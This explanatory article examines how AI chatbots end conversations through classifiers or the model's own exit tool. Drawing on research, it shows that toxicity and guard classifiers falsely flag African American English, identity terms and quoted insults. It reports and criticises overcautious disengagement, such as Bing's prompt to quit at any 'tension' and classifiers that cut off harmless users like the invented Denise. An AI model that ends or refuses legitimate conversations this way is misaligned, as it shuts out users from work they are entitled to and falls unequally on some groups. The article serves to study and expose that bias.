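# Unfair disengagement: when AI systems end conversations because a classifier misreads how people speak

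## How AI systems come to end conversations over a user's conduct

Some AI systems can end a conversation or restrict an account when a user appears to be abusive. Disengagement is the general name for ending, pausing or refusing to continue an interaction because of how the user behaves. A refusal is narrower, since the system declines one request but keeps the conversation open. Every disengagement depends on a conduct classifier, which is any automated system that classifies a user's behavior as abusive or not. The classifier may be a separate model that scores messages or the conversational model itself.

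Automated systems that judge abuse make more mistakes on some people's speech than on others'. Researchers have documented errors on dialect, on slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and on plain discussion of identity. Most of these studies measured errors on single messages. The claim that AI systems also end more conversations with the same people is an inference from those results.

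Denise, an invented user, speaks African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. She is making a flyer for a family reunion with a chatbot that keeps getting the date wrong. On the third attempt, she teases it by typing, "Boy you be trippin, I done told you the 14th, damn." A program that screens messages for abuse gives hers a score of 0.83, above the limit of 0.80. She sees a notice that the chat has ended because of abusive language, and the text box locks, leaving the half-finished flyer in a conversation she can't continue.

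### Four designs

What happened to Denise depended on how her chatbot's makers designed it to end conversations. They placed a separate classifier between the user and the conversational model. Such a classifier, often a small model, reads the incoming message, sometimes with a few earlier ones, and returns a score. The product's software closes the chat if the score exceeds a limit the operator has chosen. The conversational model takes no part in the decision and may never process the message.

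Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) list an automated classifier among the things that could end a conversation with Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in 2023. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* is their study of what language models do when they can leave a conversation, and it reviews earlier products that offered a way out. (Fish works at Anthropic, whose own exit feature is discussed below.) The researchers think Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output from the model. If they are right, a chat could end because of its subject even when the user was polite, and the classifier was only partly a check on conduct.

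Bing Chat also used written instructions to end conversations. An operator can place text, known as a system prompt, before every conversation for the model to read along with the user's messages. One version that Ensign and colleagues quote instructed the model to stop responding and end the conversation when it was "in a confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Another, from a copy of the prompt that someone posted online in February 2023, included the instruction that "Sydney", Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot, "should disengage gracefully" on detecting adversarial behavior. With this design, the model decides whether the condition holds by interpreting words such as "tension", without a score to go by, and other software must then close the chat. One simple method, which Ensign and colleagues tried in their own experiments, is to end the conversation when the model writes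 a fixed string of characters.

The word "tension" is broad. A user who points out for the third time that an answer is wrong creates tension, but so does the model by getting the answer wrong, and the instruction as quoted doesn't distinguish between the two. Users did complain that Bing quit too often, and one 2023 thread on Microsoft's community forum was titled "Bing keeps ending my conversation for no freaking reason". Such complaints show that users couldn't explain why some chats ended, but they are weak evidence of how often Bing ended chats wrongly. People post when they are annoyed, and nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many chats Bing ended and how many of those involved real abuse.

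The third design gives the model a tool for ending the conversation. A tool is a function in the surrounding software that the model can call by writing a short command in a set format. The operator writes a description of what the tool does and when to use it. At each turn, the model receives this description and the conversation so far, and it can either reply or call the tool. If it calls the tool, the software ends the conversation.

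Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has had a tool for ending conversations since the summer of 2025. Anthropic's announcement of 15 August, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), limited the tool to the company's consumer chat interfaces and to two situations. Claude may end a chat when the user asks it to, or as a last resort when harm or abuse persists, several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic directed Claude not to end a conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The tool description that the model sees, which Ensign and colleagues summarise from an image posted in July 2025, also requires Claude to give an explicit warning before using the tool and forbids its use in any mental health crisis.

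The user can't send new messages in the ended conversation, but can still use other conversations on the account or start a new one at once. The user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch, an option Anthropic added so that people would not lose long-running work. If Denise had been using Claude, she could have recovered her flyer this way. Someone who thinks the exit was a mistake can press the thumbs-down or feedback button, but this is much less than an appeal (appeals are covered in a later section).

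The decision to end a conversation is made by Claude itself, not by a separate toxicity detector that scores the user's messages. The model that has been writing the replies considers the whole exchange, including its own mistakes and the user's reactions to them, and ends the conversation only if it judges that a last resort is needed. This has a clear advantage over scoring messages one at a time, because a sentence that looks hostile alone may look like teasing after twenty friendly turns. But outsiders have no score to inspect, and the model's idea of what abuse sounds like comes from training and can't be read off as a rule.

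It is hard for outsiders to tell how often Claude ends conversations. When the feature came out, The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* described a reporter's attempt to provoke the model into leaving, but it kept chatting. This is consistent with a high threshold for ending conversations, but it was only one attempt. Goa (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Anthropic had published no figures on how often Claude uses the tool. In experiments, researchers have found that how often models leave conversations varies enormously from model to model.

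The last design penalizes the user's account, which affects every later chat, unlike closing a single chat. A model, a monitoring system that looks across many conversations, or a member of staff can judge the user's conduct, and the penalties range from a warning to permanent exclusion.

Auren, a subscription app for personal growth built on Claude, combines this design with the tool. According to Ensign and colleagues, the model in Auren can block a user from all chats for a length of time it chooses. Repeated or very serious infractions bring longer timeouts and eventually a permanent ban. Bans tend to follow only abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service, though this comes from a post about what testers had seen before March 2025 and may not describe the app's later behavior. Ensign and colleagues like the graded approach because a short timeout is a milder response to a doubtful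 case than a permanent block. They also suggest a variant in which the model may decline to reply until the user changes the subject or calms down.

Because escalating timeouts take earlier ones into account, they compound a classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misreads the way someone talks, that person will go on talking the same way after the first timeout, and the second will be longer. When a system ends only the current chat, as Claude does, no penalty carries over to the next one.

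### Anthropic's rule of November 2026

For its first year, Claude's ability to end conversations was a product feature with no matching rule for users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced a revised policy whose subjects include abusive behavior toward the company's models. The policy took effect on 12 November and forbids users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Wojcik (2026), in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account*, notes that the rule appears under a heading on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, alongside rules against harassing real people and spreading intimate images without consent.

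The announcement, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), narrows the rule to "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It excludes ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, and testing or research on the models. Under that wording, the ban doesn't apply to Denise, who was frustrated, had a purpose, and swore once.

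Claude's ability to end conversations "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism", according to the announcement quoted by Wojcik, although several headlines in October said that people could now lose their accounts for being rude to Claude. The talk of suspension comes from a general sentence in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers every rule in the document, from weapons to elections, and says that if the company suspects a violation it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". The company has neither promised to use this power against people who are cruel to Claude nor ruled it out. Wojcik searched the web on 28 November, a little over two weeks after the rule came into force, and found no published report of anyone losing an account under it.

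Anthropic often uses its general power to penalize accounts. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers violations of every kind and predates the new rule, so it doesn't measure abuse of models.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) noted that the announcement sets no precise threshold for when repeated behavior becomes prohibited cruelty. Wojcik reports that the news site Gizmodo asked Anthropic what counts as abuse and had received no answer by the time it published. Applying the rule therefore depends on interpreting "sustained", "needless" and "no discernible purpose". "Sustained" can be checked by counting, but the other two require a judge to infer what a person meant from their words, so an exclusion for frustration protects only users whose frustration the judge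 can recognise.

The rule also applies to everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including developers who build on Claude and the people who use what they build, whereas Claude can end chats only on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. On Wojcik's reading, the general sentence about warnings and suspensions applies elsewhere. Anthropic enforces its policy through detection and monitoring run by its Safeguards Team. A separate detector could therefore trigger an account penalty, even though Claude ends chats without one, and the detector and Claude might misread different people.

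### Why companies build exits

Anthropic's main stated reason for letting Claude end conversations is the model's welfare. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether its interests count for their own sake, and is looking for precautions that are easy to take in case they do. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic examined the model's stated and behavioral preferences. It reported a strong preference against harmful tasks, a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and a tendency to end harmful conversations in simulations that allowed it. These responses came mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals. Ensign and colleagues argue from consent, since a model currently has to keep answering a user who insults it at length, even when it states a wish to leave. They add that consent may make no sense for a language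 model.

Many people reject the idea that AI could be conscious. Goa names Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, and Pope Leo XIV among those who have done so publicly. Fish put the probability for Claude at 15% in 2025. Nobody knows how to settle the matter, but the argument for letting Claude end conversations requires only that the chance be high enough to justify a precaution and that the precaution place little burden on users. The fairness question is about how that burden is distributed. Anthropic expects that the vast majority of users will never notice the feature, but a precaution that burdens users little on average can still fall repeatedly on the same few people.

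The second reason is to limit misuse. A user who keeps pressing for forbidden material can try again with every message while the chat is open, and closing it at least forces a restart. Anthropic mentions this more briefly, as a "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards". Some experimental evidence supports treating an exit as a safeguard distinct from refusal. Ensign and colleagues found that in two small open models, jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, made refusals rarer and exits more common. They also make a more speculative safety argument that a system held in situations contrary to its preferences may be more likely to misbehave, and that an exit could build goodwill between people and AI systems.

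A rule against cruelty to models may also be meant to discourage habits of cruelty in people. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reads the policy as an attempt to discourage deliberate mistreatment, and separates people who want to use, challenge or test an AI from those who come back only to abuse it. The rule's place in the policy, beside the harassment of people, fits that reading. One can want to discourage such habits without believing that Claude feels anything. But norms of conduct, including what counts as rude, vary between communities, so a company that enforces politeness through a model has to choose which community's norms to apply, or leave that choice to the model.

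### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Researchers compare the mistakes these designs make using terms from the study of classifiers. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be abusive, usually given as a number between 0 and 1. A message counts as abusive if its score is above the threshold, which was 0.80 in Denise's case. Her message was a false flag, a harmless message that the classifier marked as abusive. The opposite error is a miss, an abusive message that the classifier fails to mark.

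Suppose two groups of users each send 1,000 messages, 950 harmless and 50 abusive. The same classifier screens all the messages using the same threshold. The counts below are made up for illustration.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, flagged | 19 | 57 |
| Harmless, passed | 931 | 893 |
| Abusive, flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Abusive, passed | 10 | 10 |
| False flag rate | 19 of 950 = 2% | 57 of 950 = 6% |
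| Miss rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 10 of 50 = 20% |

The false flag rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of abusive messages that it doesn't. The two groups behave equally well, and the classifier catches the same share of each group's abuse. But it flags 97 messages from group B and 59 from group A, so a moderator who looked only at these totals might conclude that group B is more abusive. About a third of group A's flags are mistakes (19 of 59), compared with well over half of group B's (57 of 97).

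This is disparate impact, in which a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another. The rule doesn't mention group B, and its threshold is the same for everyone. The unequal result comes from the scores.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 would let through Denise's message and other harmless messages that score in the 0.80s, but also some abuse. Fewer false flags generally mean more missed abuse, so an operator has to choose how much of each to accept. The gap between the groups may shrink or persist, depending on how each group's scores are distributed.

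The same terms apply to a model that decides for itself, although it has no score or threshold that anyone can adjust. Claude makes a false flag when it leaves a harmless user and a miss when it stays with an abusive one. The wording of the tool takes the place of a threshold. "Last resort" works like a high threshold, but Ensign and colleagues point out that the phrase may keep a model in conversations it has good reason to leave. Strict wording should make wrongful exits rare, but it does not by itself make them equally rare across groups. False flag rates of 0.02% in one group and 0.06% in another have the same ratio as those in the table, though they affect fewer people.

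The table also depends on human judgment, because someone must read the messages in its first row and judge them harmless before anyone can count the classifier's mistakes. In practice, a paid annotator makes that judgment from a line of text, without seeing who said it or in what setting. The classifier learns what abuse is from the same annotators' labels.

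## Why ordinary dialect is scored as abuse

Researchers choose messages, annotators label them, and a classifier learns from the labels. Mistakes about African American English can enter at any of these steps. The clearest evidence comes from tweets, because research on abusive language has used Twitter more than any other source.

### Collecting the posts

Antigoni Founta and colleagues, who published one of the largest labeled datasets in 2018, estimated that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Annotators labeling a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless tweets, so researchers usually search for words they expect abusers to use. Thomas Davidson and three colleagues searched for about 1,000 terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech, and published 24,783 labeled tweets in 2017 (the Davidson dataset). Founta's team began with random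 tweets and added negative ones that contained Hatebase terms, for a total of about 100,000 (the Founta dataset).

A keyword search also picks up people who use the keywords innocently. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) audits five datasets, including Davidson's own. It explains that some Hatebase terms are common in everyday AAE and that Twitter users wrote those terms more often than others in the lexicon, so the search brought in a disproportionate amount of AAE. For example, Black speakers typically use the n-word spelled with a final -a innocuously. It appeared in about 2.25% of tweets by people who wrote mostly AAE, and in 0.15% of tweets by people who wrote mostly "white-aligned" English, meaning language statistically associated with white neighborhoods.

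The search also left few harmless examples of any kind. Annotators labeled 19,190 tweets in the Davidson dataset offensive, 1,430 hate speech, and 4,163, about one in six, neither. A classifier trained on these tweets gets many examples of AAE, but comparatively few labeled harmless.

### Labeling the posts

Crowdworkers labeled both datasets, with at least three workers per tweet in the Davidson dataset and five in the Founta dataset. Davidson's team told them to judge the whole tweet and its likely context, not any single word. Many still labeled tweets with the -a spelling as offensive. A single tweet gives little context, and some workers may have lacked the background to supply it. Nearly half of the Founta workers were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues point out that Founta's team did not consider whether this affected the labels.

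Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, checked whether the labels in these two datasets followed dialect. They estimated dialect with a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had trained on about 60 million geotagged tweets. The model links the words in tweets to census data on race and ethnicity where the tweets were sent, and estimates the probability that a new tweet is in AAE. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson dataset (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta dataset (r = 0.35), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

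The correlations don't prove that annotators misread the tweets, because accurate labels would produce the same pattern if the keyword search had picked out AAE tweets that were ruder than average. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment in which separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets but received different information about them. Each tweet got five ratings per group. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

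| What annotators saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the drops were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. But besides naming a dialect, the extra instructions told workers that the -a spelling and the suffix "-ass" "are considered harmless in African American English", so some workers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Sap and colleagues add that people may have tried not to seem prejudiced, and that about three quarters of the workers were white. Even so, the same tweets got different labels, so the labels can't depend only on how rude a tweet is.

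Annotators' beliefs only weakly predict how they rate posts in AAE. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people rated 15 posts, five of them in AAE with no swearing and no racist content. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No belief was significantly associated with how offensive people found these posts. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, some of which contained swearing, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The paper's phrase "strong associations" fits its results on anti-Black posts much better than its results on AAE.

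The researchers had also expected white annotators to find the AAE posts more offensive than Black annotators did, but they found no significant difference. Only 13% of the 641 annotators were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result gives little reason to think that hiring more Black annotators would fix the labels if they also had to judge isolated posts by strangers.

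### What the classifier learns from the labels

A simple classifier gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word appears mostly in posts labeled abusive and negative if it appears mostly in harmless ones. To score a message, the classifier adds the weights of its words to a fixed starting value and converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z).

Suppose the classifier that ended Denise's chat worked this way, with a starting value of −1.5 and weights of 0.3 for "boy", 0.9 for "trippin", 1.9 for "damn" and zero for everything else. Her message would total 1.6, which gives the score of 0.83 that put her over the limit of 0.80. If she had typed "You keep getting this wrong, I already told you the 14th, damn", the total would be 0.4 and the score 0.60, well under the limit. The swear word raises the score most in both versions, but only the AAE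 version has two other words that raise it, and neither is abusive.

Sap and colleagues fitted simple classifiers of this kind to both datasets. In the Founta dataset, the words with the most weight toward "hateful" were the -a spelling of the n-word and its plural. To test whether a few words explained the correlations between AAE and the labels, the researchers removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated. Nearly all the correlations persisted, but the one between AAE and "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the n-word tweets.

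Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effect of swearing from that of grammar. They trained two classifiers, one on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, using BERT, a neural network that processes words in context. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that Blodgett's model rated as very likely AAE. In about 6,000 tweets with swear words, they replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning. The share that the Davidson-trained classifier labeled offensive fell from 96% to 64%. With the Founta-trained classifier, the share labeled "hate" fell from 28% to 5.5%, and the share labeled "abusive" fell from 68% to 51%.

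Swearing therefore matters a great deal, although its exact share is uncertain. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swearing experiment and found an effect in the same direction, but its size depended heavily on the list of replacement words. The 96% also partly reflects how the Davidson dataset defines "offensive", which covers profanity whether or not it hurts anyone. An operator who closes chats based on that label has in effect banned swearing.

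Most of these tweets still received an abusive label of some kind after their swear words were replaced. Some replacements had failed. In a sample of 50, the researchers judged 78% to be free of swear words and identical in meaning to the original. But even successful replacements did not always help. "Nah you my man bruh" is a friendly remark whose original had the n-word in place of "man", yet one classifier still labeled it offensive and the other labeled it abusive.

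Grammar seemed to make little difference among the AAE tweets that Harris and colleagues studied. They looked for four kinds of AAE construction, including the habitual "be" of "he be working out" and the multiple negatives of "don't want no teacher". For each kind, between 25% and 29% of tweets were labeled offensive, compared with 28% of the whole set. Because all the tweets were in AAE, these figures don't show whether a sentence with AAE grammar scores higher than the same sentence in standard grammar. Harris and colleagues suggest making that comparison in future work.

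Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six scoring methods and found that most were biased against AAE expressions even after controlling for grammar, types of vocabulary and meaning. Two of the four datasets came from spoken interviews, so the problem isn't confined to social media writing.

### From a score to a false flag

When Sap and colleagues tested Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, for their 2019 study, it gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can mean "him". The researchers chose pairs like this to illustrate how far apart two harmless sentences can score, so the pairs provide little evidence of how often this happens.

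Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not been trained on. Of the tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the Davidson-trained classifier marked 46.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The corresponding figures for the "abusive" label in the Founta dataset were 26.0% and 4.5%. These figures only approximate how often harmless tweets were flagged, because tweets that annotators had put in another bad category, such as hate speech, also count as "not offensive".

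The Davidson-trained classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Most AAE tweets in the dataset were labeled "offensive", so a classifier that calls nearly all AAE offensive usually matches the labels. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that it served AAE speakers better. The classifier also passed 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labeled offensive or hateful, compared with 1.1% of those in AAE.

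The 46.3% rate could be too high or too low for ordinary speech. The tweets came from a search for hate terms, so even the harmless ones probably contain rougher language than most people's everyday messages, which would inflate the rate. But the test also assumes the annotators' labels are correct. If annotators wrongly labeled a friendly AAE tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the test counted the classifier's error as a correct answer, which would lower the rate.

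Dialect is also only a rough guide to a speaker's race. Many Black Americans don't use AAE in every setting, or at all, and some people who aren't Black do. When Sap and colleagues ran the Davidson-trained classifier on a large collection of tweets sorted by estimated dialect, it gave tweets in AAE an average 38.7% probability of being "offensive", compared with 18.5% for white-aligned English, a ratio of 2.1. On tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users, a ratio of 1.5. The classifier penalizes a way of writing, so the effect can be severe for Denise and almost absent for a Black user who writes to chatbots in standard English.

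Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other datasets they audited, which came from Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, from Waseem alone, and from a team led by Jennifer Golbeck. They trained a classifier on each dataset and compared how often it flagged tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE and by people who wrote mostly in white-aligned English. The table shows one label from each dataset.

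| Dataset | Annotators | Label | AAE | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Waseem recruited feminist and anti-racist activists for their expertise, but a classifier trained on their labels still flagged African American English (AAE) about twice as often. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data labeled fewer AAE tweets racist, though it rarely labeled any tweet racist. No other label was clearly applied less often to AAE tweets.

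These percentages count all flags, including correct ones, because nobody had checked which tweets were really abusive. If one group's tweets contained more sexism, a perfect classifier would flag more of them too. As a partial check, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared a particular word. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the -a spelling, the Davidson-trained classifier labeled 58% of the AAE tweets hate speech, against 65% of the white-aligned ones. It labeled nearly all the remaining tweets in both groups offensive. A system that ends chats on any abusive label would therefore still cut off AAE speakers more often, because they use the word far more.

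A newer test shows how an average score can mislead. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English, a ratio Ghimire reports as 1.8. The average score for identity hate, which the model rates separately, was 8.8 times as high for AAE but still below 0.05.

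Two sets of messages can have the same average score but differ in how many cross a threshold. A threshold of 0.80 catches none of a hundred messages that all score 0.28, but it catches 28 if 28 score 1 and the other 72 score 0. The toxic-bert scores are closer to the second case. The median AAE tweet scored about 0.05, so most AAE speakers' tweets were well below that threshold, and a minority of high scores pulled up the average.

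Ghimire also calculated the share of tweets that would be flagged at each threshold, and it was higher for AAE at all but the extreme thresholds. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than the averages are. But Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and acknowledges that some may not have been. The dialect labels, which came from Blodgett's model, could also be based on very little text. One tweet in the AAE sample consisted entirely of "Smh", a common abbreviation for "shaking my head".

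### Guard models and messages to chatbots

Results from tweets may not carry over to chatbots, where the gap could be larger or smaller than on Twitter. A tweet usually addresses followers or a friend, whereas Denise was writing to the system that had just got her date wrong, so the "you" in her message was the chatbot. A classifier may score complaints aimed at "you" higher than those about somebody else. But people who use AAE with friends may switch to standard English for a machine, which would mean fewer false flags.

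Guard models are closer to this setting. They are language models trained to label messages to or from another model as safe or unsafe. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested three of them (PolyGuard and a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard), along with an older kind of toxicity classifier and a simple list of offensive words.

The researchers used published test sentences in eleven languages that native speakers had written or checked. Some were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. The others were harmless but resembled hate on the surface, for example because they contained profanity or named a minority. A system that scores sentences by what they do should rank the hateful ones above the harmless ones. The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, so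 guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Their standard for comparison was how well individual native speakers had sorted the same sentences.

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably below native speakers. In English, native speakers scored 0.99, the guard models scored between 0.73 and 0.87, and the older classifier scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers' score was low because annotators had called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. Their score in English was unusually high because that test kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed, but systems also fell short in 46 of the 50 combinations in other languages.

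Larger models can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 41% of the harmless English cases and missed 15% of the hateful ones, while the large version flagged 26% and missed 9%. PolyGuard missed less than 1% of the hateful cases but flagged 61% of the harmless ones. The test writers chose sentences that are easy to confuse with hate, so chatbot users should expect much lower rates on everyday messages. The guard models were also designed for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy.

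All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops software for detecting harmful behavior in online conversations. Sabadin founded and runs it, Harding co-founded it, and Kingston advises it. They disclose an interest in persuading others to judge messages by what they do instead of by their words. They didn't test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code and results, so others can check the figures. Their experiment supports the criticism of existing systems, but it doesn't test whether software built on their approach would do better.

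The study didn't compare dialects of English, so it doesn't show whether the guard models treat AAE speakers worse than others. Its results fit the explanation that classifiers rely too much on the surface of a sentence, and that problem isn't limited to dialect. The small Qwen3Guard flagged roughly two thirds of the sentences in which someone quoted or mentioned hate speech to condemn it.

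## When discussing identity or reporting abuse is flagged

Classifiers also make mistakes on standard English messages that mention certain groups of people. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic, although the sentences differ by one word and neither insults anyone.

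### How an identity term becomes a signal of abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, traced this error to their own training data. They studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labeled each comment toxic or not. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

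The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, about 0.29% of all comments (3% of 9.6%) were toxic and contained "gay", so more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic. The last column of the table gives this share for other terms, and is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

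| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

With these data, a classifier that marks every comment containing "gay" as toxic is right more often than wrong. It needs many harmless comments with that word to learn that the other words matter more, and the talk pages contained few. Unlike the dialect errors, this error can arise even if annotators label every comment correctly.

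Ordinary test data would hardly reveal the problem, because so few comments contain any one of these terms. Dixon and colleagues therefore inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so any difference between terms in the false flag rate comes from the terms themselves.

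To measure the bias, they calculated the false flag rate F for all the harmless sentences and the rate Fₜ for the sentences with each term t. They added up the gaps |F − Fₜ| over all the terms. If the overall rate were 10%, a term with a rate of 40% would add 30 points to the sum and a term with a rate of 2% would add 8. The sum would be zero if every term's rate matched the overall rate.

To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed terms. They assumed that encyclopedia text is harmless, and raters confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its toxic share down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short.

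The sum of the gaps fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding 4,620 random passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not the amount of data. On ordinary comments, the chance that a toxic comment scored higher than a harmless one barely changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after). The remedy took little effort, but most of the disparity remained, and it helps only with terms that somebody has thought to list. Template sentences are also simpler than real speech. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later introduced a large test set of real online comments.

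Dixon and colleagues point out that the harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same people may see their comments published sooner. Ending a chat over a high score is much more like deleting a comment than reviewing it early.

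### Quoting an insult to ask for help

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to refer to fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to refer to the word itself. Someone who shouts a slur at a neighbor uses it, and the neighbor who quotes it to the police mentions it.

Omar, another invented user, types to a chatbot, "A coworker sent me this: 'Muslims are scum.' How should I reply?" Suppose the operator screens messages with a simple word-weight classifier like the one that scored Denise's message. It starts at −1.5 and adds 0.8 for "Muslims", 2.4 for "scum", −0.2 for "reply" and zero for every other word. The coworker's sentence totals 1.7, for a score of 0.85. Omar's message totals 1.5, for a score of 0.82. With a threshold of 0.80, the classifier labels both as abusive.

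A classifier that adds up word weights can't capture how "sent me this" changes the meaning of the words after it. A neural network that processes words in context can learn this, but only if its training data includes similar messages with suitable labels. Annotators often have to say whether a text "contains" rude or hateful language. Omar's message does contain it, so an annotator who answers literally will label his request for help as toxic.

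Omar might also paste the insult on its own and ask his question in the next message. Nobody could tell from the first message whether he was quoting or attacking, so even a perfect classifier that reads one message at a time might flag him. A conversational model can ask what he wants or wait for his question, but if software closes the chat after one high score, he has no chance to explain.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether language models can make the distinction. They used counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false statements. Such replies often repeat the words they reject, as in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes".

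The researchers asked GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best models, whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. The model labeled 20% of the mentions as uses and 4% of the uses as mentions. The researchers then tested how several systems detect hate speech. GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of the counter-speech, GPT-3.5 flagged 11.1%, and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20%.

Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of those it had correctly recognized as mentions. This fits the idea that confusing use with mention causes false flags, although some replies may be hard to classify in both tasks. GPT-4 also flagged a larger share of replies to hatred of Jewish people (12.2%) than of replies to hatred of Muslims (4.8%) or women (1.2%).

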